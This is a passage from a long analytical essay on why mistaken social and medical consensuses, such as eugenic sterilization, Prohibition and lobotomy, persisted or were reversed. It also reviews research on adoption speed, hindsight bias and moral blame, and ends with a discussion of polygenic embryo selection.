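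Sterilization is the clearest example of evidence failing to reverse a consensus by itself. According to Cohen, it began to lose favor only in the 1960s, when popular attitudes toward disabled people and other marginalized groups changed. By then, the scientific case against it had been public for about thirty years. Values had changed, as more people had come to think that patients in institutions had rights the state should respect. The evidence still mattered, because once voters cared about the patients, supporters could no longer answer them by claiming that science required the operation.

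Evidence worked best in the ritual abuse cases. The New Jersey court could turn research on interviews into a binding rule, and a defendant was asking it to do so. Nobody was in the court's position in 1935. The Carnegie committee could tell Laughlin to stop campaigning, but it had no power over a hospital in Virginia.

### What kept the practices going

Entrenchment means the laws, careers, budgets, liabilities and procedures that keep a practice going after its grounds have weakened. Prohibition was formally the most entrenched of the six. Repeal needed two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, whereas a state could repeal its sterilization law with an ordinary majority in its legislature. But Prohibition lasted fourteen years, and most sterilization laws lasted several decades.

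The problems Prohibition caused were much harder to ignore. Federal prosecutions under the liquor laws rose from just over 100 per million people in 1920 to almost 500 in 1925, when they made up about 80 percent of all federal criminal prosecutions. Courts were so congested that some held "bargain days", when offenders pleaded guilty and paid a small fine. Enforcement also depended heavily on local police, so cities where the ban was unpopular could relax enforcement without waiting for a constitutional amendment.

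Drinkers and brewery workers could vote, and some opponents of Prohibition were very rich, but the people whom states sterilized had far less public standing. In the five years after 1927, 67 percent of the institutionalized people sterilized were women, and many were poor. Some entered an institution only for the operation and then went home. At least fifteen states repealed their sterilization laws from 1965 to 1979, but repeal did not always end the practice. Virginia repealed its 1924 statute in 1974, but other provisions still allowed the operation, and Buck's former institution performed two sterilizations in 1978 and two more in 1979.

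Redress took even longer. Reason's *Compulsory Sterilization, State by State* repeats Kaelber's estimate that North Carolina performed more than 7,600 sterilizations from 1929 through 1973. The state set up its compensation fund in 2013, forty years after the sterilizations ended.

Sterilization continued partly because it saved institutions money whether or not the claims about heredity were true. In his 1932 annual report, John Bell, who ran the Virginia institution, wrote that nearly all of the sterilized inmates had returned to their families, relieving the state of an "immense financial burden". He also claimed savings from preventing the birth of defective descendants. Geneticists could refute that second claim, but discharging inmates did save the state money. Crowded mental hospitals had a similar reason to favor lobotomy. Chlorpromazine weakened that reason by giving them another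 way to calm patients and send some of them home. Institutions that wanted to discharge young women without the risk of pregnancy had no comparable drug. Purdue had an even more direct incentive, since it made money from each OxyContin prescription.

Professional reputation kept some people from admitting error. Laughlin ignored the 1935 committee and accepted an honorary degree from a Nazi-controlled university the following year. He left only after the Carnegie Institution offered him a lifetime pension, and even then he tried to reverse his decision. DiIulio gave up his forecast more gracefully, though he defended the data behind it. Reputation can also help a reversal. Pearl's attack on eugenics carried more weight because he had once been an active supporter.

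Strode may have delayed the reversal by keeping quiet. He had persuaded the hospital board to drop sterilization in 1921, and after drafting the law he persuaded it to wait for court approval before operating on anyone, which held up sterilizations in Virginia for three years. After he won in the Supreme Court, he turned down an invitation to write about the case and almost never mentioned sterilization in public again. Cohen thinks Strode may not have fully agreed with the program. If so, the lawyer best placed to criticize it kept his doubts to himself. The evidence is mixed, however, because in 1936 he listed "carefully guarded" sterilization among ways to reduce crime.

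Convictions are hard to reverse for a different reason. Courts must undo them one at a time, whereas a repealed law stops applying to everyone at once. The New Jersey court's new rules for child witnesses did nothing for Fran and Dan Keller, who stayed in prison in Texas until 2013. Courts have a good reason to resist reopening cases, since no case would ever end if either side could reopen it at will, but the burden falls on people who have already lost.

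Fear of liability discouraged some of these practices, but it could also delay an admission that they were wrong. Before *Buck v. Bell*, it helped restrain sterilization. Doctors sterilized 322 institutionalized people in 1925, and 2,362 in 1928 and 1929 together, after the Supreme Court had removed the main legal risk. In the 1990s, lawsuits by former patients gave hospitals and insurers a reason to stop paying for therapy meant to recover memories of satanic cults. But a government that may have to pay victims has a reason not to admit a wrong. Japan's government argued until 2024 that sterilized people had sued too late.

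### Too many causes for six cases

Prohibition was reversed quickly and sterilization slowly, which suggests that victims' public standing mattered more than the formal difficulty of changing the law. But Prohibition also ended during an economic collapse, and a ban on beer affects many more people than a surgical program inside state institutions. Any of these three factors could explain the difference in speed.

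More careful reading cannot solve this problem. If each of the six forms of entrenchment, from supermajority rules to low standing, is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Some forms also tend to occur together. Patients in state institutions had little public standing and also cost the state money, so their history alone cannot show which mattered more.

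Saying that one kind of evidence "mattered most" requires guessing what would have happened without it. Lobotomies declined in Britain after chlorpromazine arrived, but Swedish hospitals were already phasing out the standard operation. All six American cases also took place in a federal system with powerful courts, so they cannot show how reversal works without one. The lags between contrary evidence and reversal depend on disputed dates, but the lag for Prohibition was shorter than the lag for sterilization on any of the dates above.

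Larger samples can separate a few of these causes, though they cover less dramatic practices.

### A hospital practice that one trial started

Blood sugar often rises in very sick patients. In 2001, a trial in Leuven, Belgium, suggested that holding it within a narrow, normal range saved lives in intensive care. In 2009, a larger trial called NICE-SUGAR found that this tight control increased deaths. *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine* (Niven, 2015) says the second trial had more rigorous methods.

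In *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care*, Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015) checked whether hospitals had adopted tight blood sugar control when the evidence supported it and abandoned it when later evidence did not. Their interrupted time series covered 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. They classified each patient by the most extreme blood sugar reading on the first day. A reading from 80 to 110 milligrams per deciliter counted as tight control, and one below 70 as dangerously low.

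Before the Leuven trial, 17.2 percent of patients had tight control. Afterwards, that share grew by 1.7 percent of its own size each quarter. At that rate, it would have reached 26 to 29 percent over the roughly thirty quarters between Leuven and NICE-SUGAR, depending on whether the increases compound. After NICE-SUGAR, the share did not change. If doctors had abandoned tight control as fast as they had adopted it, the share would have fallen by about a fifth by the end of 2012.

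The title of the American College of Physicians' *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) summarizes the difference, though even adoption was gradual, not a rush after a single result. Doctors did respond to NICE-SUGAR in one way. The share of patients with dangerously low readings immediately fell by a relative 22.4 percent and stayed at the lower level. Doctors may have kept the old target but taken more care not to overshoot it. A first-day reading cannot confirm this because it shows the patient's blood sugar, not the doctor's target.

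No law required tight control, and doctors could stop without a court's permission. By Prasad and Cifu's definition, the medical reversal took place in 2009, when the better trial contradicted the practice. Niven and colleagues found almost no reversal in hospital practice during the nearly four years that followed. Habit, local protocols and faith in the first trial are possible reasons, but the data do not distinguish among them. The result at least shows that a response lag can occur without a statute or a supermajority rule.

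### How long laws and programs last

Laws can also last when nobody is working hard to defend them. *How long do policy changes matter?*, an economist's summary of his own research, describes more than 800 state policies that American voters approved or rejected in referendums since 1900, all by votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing.

The method is a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. A proposal that wins 50.5 percent of the vote is probably about as popular as one that wins 49.5 percent. If the first is much more likely to be law decades later, that is probably because it passed, not because voters liked it more.

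A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed ones passed within the first few decades, but after that the gap hardly closed. The economist found no sign that people changed their minds once a law was in place, or that laws created their own support. The explanation that fit best was that politicians and voters move on to other subjects after the vote, and the law stays as it was. Policies that attracted more public attention were somewhat less persistent.

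This fits the contrast between Prohibition, which was in the news the whole time it was in force, and sterilization statutes, which most voters had little occasion to think about. The study also found that repeal was slightly less common in states that require more than a simple majority, though the estimate was imprecise. Laws persisted strongly in the other states too, so supermajority rules cannot be the main reason that laws survive.

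The study measures whether a policy, or some version of it, remained in force. It does not estimate how long mistaken laws last, because many of the surviving policies may be good laws that voters would approve again. But it suggests that a law's survival for fifty years is weak evidence that people still support it.

Federal programs seem less durable. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that people think government programs last forever because they notice only the ones that survived, such as Social Security. He cited research estimating that a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between 34 and 40 percent would do so within the decade. This figure is not directly comparable with the referendum results because it includes programs that merely changed. But programs may still be less durable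 because they need money in every budget, while a sterilization law needs no funding to stay on the books.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (2018) presents a formal model in which politicians wait to close an agency until they have learned enough about it, because closure is costly and hard to undo. The risk of closure therefore does not simply fall with age, contrary to older writers on bureaucracy, who held that agencies become safer the longer they live. This response lag is rational, since a legislator who is unsure whether a program has failed may do better to wait for another year's results, although in the sterilization case another year meant more than a thousand operations.

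Learning is only part of the explanation. Howell and Berry, two political scientists at the University of Chicago, traced all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to the university's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress cut, altered or ended programs more often when control had passed between parties, and the number of programs ended rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration. Many of the people judging the evidence about those programs were new that year, though the evidence itself is unlikely to have changed much.

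## Whether fast adoption predicts reversal

Mistaken practices are hard to stop once laws and budgets support them, so it would help to recognize them early. Conservative thinkers have long treated fast adoption as a warning sign, arguing that norms people have tested slowly deserve more trust.

### The traditionalist argument

Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that each person's stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and later books that groups try different rules, and those with useful rules prosper and attract imitators. A rule that survives this process may therefore be useful for reasons none of its followers could state.

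The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon spend several days scraping, grating, washing and boiling bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. A cook who skipped the most tedious steps would notice nothing wrong at first, because the remaining cyanide would do its damage over years.

These arguments support old norms, but distrusting fast ones requires a further argument. When a norm spreads slowly, some places try it before others, so its harms can appear while most people are still free to refuse it. Hayek preferred moral conventions to laws partly for this reason, since a few people can break a convention and others can see what happens. But a slow trial helps only if people pay attention to the results. For example, Maine and Kansas had banned liquor for decades before the United States adopted Prohibition.

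In *A Constitution of Many Minds* (2009), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a tradition carries the wisdom of many people only if many people judged it for themselves. If most people copied their parents, as in an information cascade, a thousand years of practice may contain little more evidence than the first few generations had.

### What a list of reversals leaves out

The six American cases cannot test the traditionalist claim, even if all of them were fast, which depends on the starting date chosen for each. The table uses invented numbers for two imaginary societies, A and B, that each adopted many new norms over a century.

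| Invented figures | A: later judged mistaken | A: lasted | B: later judged mistaken | B: lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted fast | 20 | 30 | 20 | 180 |
| Adopted slowly | 10 | 90 | 10 | 15 |

In society A, 40 percent of the fast norms turned out to be mistaken, compared with 10 percent of the slow ones, so speed was a good warning sign. In society B, the rates were reversed. But a historian who collected only the mistakes would find 20 fast norms and 10 slow ones in either society, and would probably conclude that fast adoption is dangerous.

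Studying only the fast consensuses that were later reversed means choosing cases in hindsight. To avoid this, a historian also needs to study fast changes that lasted and slowly adopted norms that were wrong. Examples of both are easy to find.

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years, then abandoned the practice quickly and for good. In a 1996 article, the political scientist Gerry Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, where nearly all girls had bound feet in 1889 and families had stopped binding them by 1919. He argues that a family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter unable to marry. Reformers therefore asked parents to pledge together that they would not bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have since argued that binding also kept girls sitting at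 handwork such as spinning, and that it declined as factories took over that work.

Acceptance of same-sex marriage also spread quickly. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans supported legal recognition in 1996 and 71 percent in 2022 and 2023. Support was 68 percent in May 2025, a drop small enough to be polling error. But among Republicans it had fallen from 55 percent in 2022 to 41 percent, which is less likely to be chance. Acceptance has lasted so far, but same-sex marriage has been legal across the United States only since 2015, a shorter time than Prohibition was in force.

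Slavery is the clearest example of a slowly adopted norm that was wrong. Many societies accepted it for thousands of years, and Aristotle defended it. British campaigners formed a national committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later. Even Burke did not think the trade's age justified it, and in 1780 he drafted a code to regulate it and prepare for its end.

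Hayek's mechanism also doesn't rule out slavery, because it favors rules that help a group prosper, and a group can prosper at the expense of members who have no say in its rules. The mechanism can also leave a harmful custom such as foot-binding in place for centuries if whoever drops it first would be worse off.

A quick reform that permanently ends an old practice provides an example of both a fast change that lasted and a slowly adopted norm that people now think wrong. But a few famous successes are no better a sample than a few famous failures. Comparing how often fast and slow norms are reversed would require a list of norms chosen without regard to how they turned out. Researchers have come closer to such a list with things that are easier to count, such as names and words.

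### First names and dog breeds

*How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes* (Berger and Le Mens, 2009) covers more than 100 years of first names in France and the United States. A name counted as abandoned when it fell below 10 percent of its peak popularity. Names that caught on faster died out faster, even after the researchers allowed for influences such as novelty. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, reports that names that reached a given level of popularity 10 percent faster declined at a 12.5 percent higher rate. Charlene, for example, rose slowly from 1910 to about 1950 and faded gradually. Tricia rose quickly to a similar peak around 1970 and was less common than Charlene by 1980. Names that caught on faster were also given to fewer children in total.

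Berger and Le Mens think parents avoid names that look like fads. They asked 661 expectant American parents how likely they were to choose each of 30 names. The parents saw no popularity figures, but they were less interested in names that had recently risen sharply. Their answers linked this lower interest to a fear that the name would soon go out of fashion. In *Preventing Cultural Tastes from Losing Popularity*, Rackowitz, Veseli and Clement (2023) report the same pattern for clothing brands.

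Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2012), in *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, found a strong correlation (0.82) between how fast 339 American names gained popularity and how fast they lost it. For 55 dog breeds registered with the American Kennel Club, the correlation was 0.53. Squaring these correlations shows that the two rates share 67 percent of their variation for names and 28 percent for breeds.

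One model explains the pattern without assuming that people fear fads. In it, people copy one another's tastes as well as their choices. If many people like a breed that few of them own, it spreads quickly because those who like it readily copy the owners they meet. But owners who don't particularly care for the breed are less likely to copy others, so they stay indifferent and pass their indifference on. As the liking disappears, people give the breed up. When many people like the breed at the start, every stage goes faster, so a fast rise comes before a fast fall without causing it.

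Bentley and Ormerod (2009) also doubt that speed is the cause. In *Traditional models already explain adoption/abandonment pattern*, they argue that Berger and Le Mens did not need new assumptions about psychology. Standard models of how a fashion spreads already produce a rise and fall of similar shape, because a name runs out of possible adopters. Berger and Le Mens had argued that such models assume a fixed pool of adopters, whereas a new set of parents names babies every year.

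Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, avoid that problem with a time delay. In their model, parents judge how common a name is from the people they know, who were named 5 to 40 years earlier. They therefore underestimate how popular the name has become among babies and keep choosing it until it is too common, after which it declines. In simulations, names rose and fell at similar speeds even though no parent noticed speed. Kessler and colleagues point out that a name may have taken off 30 years before parents start to avoid it, which is a long time to remember how fast it rose.

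The survey is the best evidence that some parents do react to speed, though calling a name unappealing is different from naming a child. A fast rise predicts a fast fall under any of these explanations, so it can serve as a warning sign whatever the cause. But someone who wants to slow a new norm down so that it lasts longer needs to know the cause. If Acerbi and colleagues are right, slowing it down would not help unless it also changed what people wanted.

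### New words in a newspaper

Denrell and Kovács's study of the New York Times comes closer to a sample chosen without regard to outcome, because it covers all 662,868 words that first appeared in the archive after 1989, including those that never caught on. They tested whether a word that had just become more common would continue to do so. Their statistical model predicts a word's mentions each year from its mentions in the previous two years, its age, the popularity of other words, and the direction of its last change.

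For all the words together, the coefficient on the direction of change was −0.238. The model works in logarithms, so this multiplies the expected number of mentions by e^−0.238, or about 0.79. A word that had just risen therefore received about 21 percent fewer mentions than the other factors would predict. Most of the words appeared only once in any year, but Denrell and Kovács got similar results when they left out words mentioned only once, which suggests that the result doesn't merely reflect words that turned up and vanished.

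They then kept only the 977 words that had behaved like fads, peaking at more than 54 mentions in a year and later falling below 7. In this group the coefficient was +0.111, which means about 12 percent more mentions after a rise. With a standard error of 0.060, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.23, so the true figure could be zero, but the estimate is still very different from −0.238.

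The way the words were chosen partly explains why the sign changed. The small group included only words that rose above 54 mentions and then almost disappeared. Most such words rise for several years in a row and then fall for several years in a row, so within the group a rise tends to follow another rise. The group excluded the many words that rose once and went no further, which would have shown the opposite pattern.

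Selection may not be the whole explanation. When Denrell and Kovács selected in the same way from simulated data with a true coefficient of 0.1, the estimate rose only to 0.122. They suggest that momentum may be real for words popular enough for people to notice the trend. Either way, someone who studied only the fads would have been wrong about new words in general, and a historian who studies only abandoned moral enthusiasms runs the same risk.

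Across all the words, those that had just risen tended to fall back, which gives the traditionalists some support. Denrell and Kovács suggest this may be because recent adopters give up more easily than long-standing ones, which could be true of moral norms too. Suppose, with invented rates, that 30 percent of new supporters and 5 percent of old ones drop a cause each year. A cause that has just grown from 70 supporters to 100 has at least 30 new ones, and would lose about 12 or 13 people the next year. One that has grown from 99 to 100 might have a single new supporter, and would lose about 5. The study could not test this explanation because it counted words, not the people who used them.

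### Drugs approved in a hurry

Drug approvals are a better comparison than names in one respect, because later evidence can show that regulators were wrong about a drug's safety, whereas a name that goes out of fashion was not a mistake.

Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA in return for faster decisions, and the agency promises to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found errors in his data. Carpenter admitted he had missed four or five of the agency's strongest safety warnings, but said the FDA's own records were also missing many.

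| Drugs approved 1993–2005 | Serious problems, original study | Serious problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Just before a deadline (88 drugs) | 14% | 15% |
| At other times (226 drugs) | 3% | 5% |

The figures come from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, where a serious problem means a "black box" warning or withdrawal from the market. The corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The gap of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but reclassifying a few drugs would change the result.

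Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in a later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), that decisions piled up before deadlines, and they again linked time pressure to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected errors in that study's data, added other factors that might explain the pattern, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the answer, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong. With so few unsafe drugs, the result evidently depends on how researchers classify them and what they adjust for.

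*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studied another kind of haste, in drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators made 18.64 percent of all approvals in December, more than twice the average for any other month, although no formal rule required it. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges later had more reported hospitalizations, life-threatening reactions and deaths, even compared with similar drugs for the same diseases. The December surge was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs earlier in the year, which suggests that they were trying to finish pending work before the year ended.

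The researchers roughly estimate that rushed approval causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. But they could not measure how many patients the drugs helped, so they do not claim that it does more harm than good. Some haste could save lives if regulators are usually too cautious.

These studies measure last-minute rushing more than overall speed. A drug approved in the last week before a ten-month deadline had a longer review than one approved in the sixth month. If the link with safety is real, it is a reason to distrust decisions officials made because time was running out. The states ratified Prohibition well within their seven-year limit, so they were not rushing to meet a deadline.

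### Medical practices that failed in trials

Surveys of medical reversals cover practices that doctors had already adopted. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and his colleagues reviewed ten years of the New England Journal of Medicine and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40 percent) contradicted the practice, 138 (38 percent) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive. A follow-up in 2019 found 396 reversals in three leading journals.

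The 2013 survey avoids one form of selection in hindsight because it counts the practices that passed their tests as well as those that failed. But its 40 percent failure rate can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers rarely spend money testing a treatment that nobody doubts, and journals may prefer surprising results.

The survey also did not compare fast-spreading practices with slow ones, so it can't show whether speed predicts failure. Tight control of blood sugar spread gradually through American intensive care units, and a better trial still contradicted it. The survey does show that wide acceptance by trained professionals is weak protection against error when nobody has run a good trial.

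### From names and drugs to morals

A moral consensus differs from a name in ways that could weaken the link between a fast rise and a fast fall. Parents who tire of a fashionable name can simply choose another, but a law passed in a burst of enthusiasm can stay in force for decades after the enthusiasm fades. Berger and Le Mens also limit their claim to tastes that express identity, and Berger told Knowledge at Wharton that a product such as a disk drive runs little risk from catching on too quickly. Some moral positions do partly express identity, and the comparison with names is closer for those.

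Drugs and medical practices most resemble the factual premise of a moral consensus, so evidence from medicine is of little help in understanding consensuses that fail because of their values.

### Other warning signs

An untested factual premise looks like a more direct warning of reversal than speed. Sterilization and long-term opioid prescribing both relied on one. The predicted harms of same-sex marriage, by contrast, could be tested, and a 2024 RAND Corporation review found no sign that legalizing it had reduced marriage or increased divorce among other couples. But nobody has counted how many lasting norms also began with untested premises, so, as with speed, the counts needed to tell whether this predicts reversal are missing.

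Suppressing dissent can keep people from seeing that a norm is wrong, however old the norm is. Southern states restricted writing against slavery, and from 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against it without debate. Enslaved people, who knew most about the harm, could not vote or testify against white people in Southern courts. A norm's long survival under such conditions is weak evidence that it is right. But free criticism does not guarantee a quick correction, as the history of lobotomy shows.

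The kind of argument behind a moral position may also matter. In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019), Pontus Strimling and his colleagues examined 44 years of American polling on moral questions. They measured how much better arguments about harm and fairness supported each position than its opposite. Positions favored by these arguments gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and those with a larger advantage gained it faster. The researchers use this to explain why opinion on gay rights changed so quickly.

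If the study's conclusion is right, fast adoption can be a sign that a position has arguments that people on both sides accept, nearly the opposite of what the traditionalists expect. But the study tracked what people came to believe, not whether those beliefs were correct. Supporters of the day-care prosecutions also argued from harm to children, and supporters of the campaign for opioids from harm to patients in pain. An argument from harm can win people over quickly even if no one has checked that the harm is real or that the remedy works.

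## When the verdict of error is disputed, and when correction goes too far

Later agreement is no better as proof than earlier agreement was, so a generation that calls an old consensus mistaken has to show that the consensus rested on a false factual premise, that its means did more harm than good, or that its aim was wrong.

| Case | False premise? | More harm than good? | Wrong aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
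| Eugenic sterilization | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Prohibition | Partly, since crime did not fall | Disputed | Disputed, over how much liberty counts |
| Lobotomy | Largely | Probably, least clearly for patients in locked wards | No |
| Ritual abuse prosecutions | Yes for the cults, disputed for some defendants | Yes | No |
| Liberal opioid prescribing | Yes | Very probably, for chronic pain | No |
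| Superpredator scare | Yes | Probably | Disputed, over what children deserve |

The verdict of error is firmest when the consensus rested on a factual claim that proved false, because the people who held the consensus would have had to accept the evidence too. John DiIulio gave up his forecast when the arrest figures contradicted it. The verdict is harder to settle when it depends on weighing harm against good, because that requires estimating what would otherwise have happened and comparing different kinds of harm. Jack Blocker and his critics largely agree that Americans drank less in the 1920s but still disagree about whether Prohibition failed.

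Verdicts that depend only on values are the easiest to reopen. Louisiana's legislators, for example, could go back to treating 17-year-olds as adults without reviving the superpredator forecast. Similarly, better genetics could not refute the later argument that sterilization spared vulnerable women unwanted pregnancies. Anyone who condemns sterilization done for that reason has to appeal to the women's right to decide for themselves.

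### Judging with the outcome known

People who look back at an error also tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this. In the first, students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students saw only the account, while others also read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes, usually a false one, as what had really happened.

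In one group, students who saw no ending gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 percent. Across all the events, students rated an outcome about 11 percentage points more likely if they believed it had happened. The outcome they believed also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who thought the British had won considered it important that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won considered this rather unimportant.

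Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. The effect shrank only slightly, to about 9 points, and was about the same when he asked a third group to guess what uninformed students had said. A historian trying to imagine what a doctor could have known in 1936 faces much the same task.

Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and a moderately large effect. The failures may not be independent, because both examined depressive symptoms and reported their main result in nearly the same words. One of them, *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though an exploratory analysis suggested a small effect. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary considerably.

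Knowing the outcome can change moral judgments as well as estimates of probability. In *Moral Hindsight*, Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer gave each of 671 people one of six dilemmas, such as whether a government may prevent famine by growing genetically modified corn that might cause allergies and damage ecosystems. When the side effects were uncertain, 31 percent judged the action impermissible. The share was 43 percent among people who learned that the harm had occurred and 19 percent among those who learned it had not.

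Only the 274 participants who said they had mainly weighed costs against benefits showed this moral effect. The others also misjudged the probabilities in hindsight, but their moral verdicts did not change. If historians resemble these participants, knowing the outcome will distort their view of whether a practice was worth its risks more than their view of whether its aim was right. But the researchers sorted participants by the reasons they gave afterwards, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

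In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń traced how a bad outcome leads to blame. In their first experiment, a strawberry farmer decides a flood is unlikely and spends her flood-protection money on new kitchens for her workers. In one version nothing happens, and in the other an unexpected storm floods the lodgings and kills three people. Participants who read about the deaths thought the farmer had less reason to expect a dry season, judged her more negligent and blamed her more. They also wanted to punish her more, and most of that increase came directly from the outcome.

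The researchers then tried to reduce the bias. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome, or to imagine other outcomes, helped somewhat. Having an expert state the actual risk worked best. For a historical case, the closest equivalent to the expert's statement is the best evidence available at the time. In 1951 that evidence favored lobotomy, which is part of why Jack Pressman's defense of the doctors is somewhat persuasive.

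Hindsight bias should make us more careful about blaming the people who believed that "feeblemindedness" was hereditary, but their belief was still mistaken, whether or not anyone could have known better in 1907.

### Can people be blamed for an error their society shared?

In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) separates whether an act was wrong from whether the person who did it is to blame. His argument against blame begins with ordinary ignorance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, a man presses a button without knowing that it will start a treadmill and make a woman fall. We would blame him only if he was to blame for not knowing.

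Rosen applies the same rule to people who do not know they are doing wrong. Suppose a superintendent sincerely believes that he ought to sterilize his patients. He is to blame only if his belief came from some earlier failure, such as refusing to examine the evidence. But he may not have known that this failure was wrong either, so we have to look for a still earlier one. The search ends only when we find something he did knowing it was wrong. Since we can rarely be sure that there was such an act, Rosen concludes that we are never entitled to blame anyone with confidence.

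The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks this kind of excuse is too easy. She argues that much of what looks like cultural blindness is "affected ignorance", in which people choose not to know something morally important that they could easily find out. Harry Laughlin fits her description well. He testified about Carrie Buck without meeting her and ignored the committee that found his office's research worthless.

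Paul Benson objects in *Culture and Responsibility* that the truth is not always easy to find. Aristotle defended slavery, but he may never have refused to examine it. His aristocratic life may have hidden the evidence that enslaved people could reason as well as he could. Botting (2015), in *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, agrees with Moody-Adams that being unable to know better is generally no excuse, but he thinks this is because people have responsibilities from belonging to a group and taking part in what it does, whether or not they avoided the truth.

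Another reply to Rosen treats moral ignorance differently from factual ignorance. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman defends the ordinary view that people who act on false moral beliefs can be to blame for what they do. On that view, a doctor whom the geneticists had misled about heredity might have an excuse, but a judge who thought the poor owed the state their fertility would not.

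Benson's objection seems right about people who had no access to better evidence or to anyone who disagreed. It is a weaker defense of the leaders of the American sterilization campaign, because Catholics, some geneticists and Oregon's voters had all objected before *Buck v. Bell*. Fischhoff's results are a reason for some caution even here, since critics who turned out to be right look more convincing now than they did then.

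### Embryo selection

Arguments about embryo selection depend partly on why eugenics was wrong. If only the coercion was wrong, parents who freely choose among their own embryos do not repeat it. If the aim of selecting people by heredity was also wrong, that objection still applies when parents choose freely.

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, sells genetic tests of embryos created through in vitro fertilization. It uses polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, the company offers to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts height, body mass index, hair and eye color, and intelligence. One patient, who paid about $10,000, said she wanted the best chance of a healthy baby, not a particular kind of child.

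In September 2026 Nucleus announced a new intelligence score. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), which summarizes the company's white paper, reports an expected gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Choosing the top embryo instead of an average one would add about 7 points, or about 5 with only five embryos. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated gains of about 3 and 2.5 points, respectively.

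The company's figures follow from its claim that the score accounts for about 19 percent of the differences in ability between siblings. Suppose half of the variance in IQ lies within families. The standard deviation among siblings is then 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points, and the part the score can predict has a standard deviation of

10.6 × √0.19 ≈ 4.6 points

The highest of ten random values averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 4.6 is about 7. But 81 percent of the differences remain unpredicted, and on the same assumptions, the lowest-scoring embryo of ten would turn out more intelligent than the highest-scoring one about 15 percent of the time. The 19 percent figure comes from siblings of European ancestry who took a test of verbal and numerical reasoning, so it may not hold for other families or for intelligence more broadly.

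Many predictions about particular embryos can therefore be wrong even when there is an average gain. A week before the announcement, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. The company said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had called polygenic embryo screening "a nascent and unproven technology" and advised against using it in clinics for now.

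If the scores became reliable, the society's objection would lose its force, but the moral objection would remain. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, applies the word to a service that parents choose for themselves. A fertility doctor who offers the Nucleus tests told CBS that "nothing is mandatory", which answers the charge of coercion but not Ball's.

History raises problems for both positions. The British bill of 1931 would have allowed only voluntary sterilization, so people who object only to coercion have to say whether the bill would have been acceptable. Many of them could reply that the patients' consent would not have been genuine. Parents can also feel pressure without any law. Fechtel argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) that screening companies push parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

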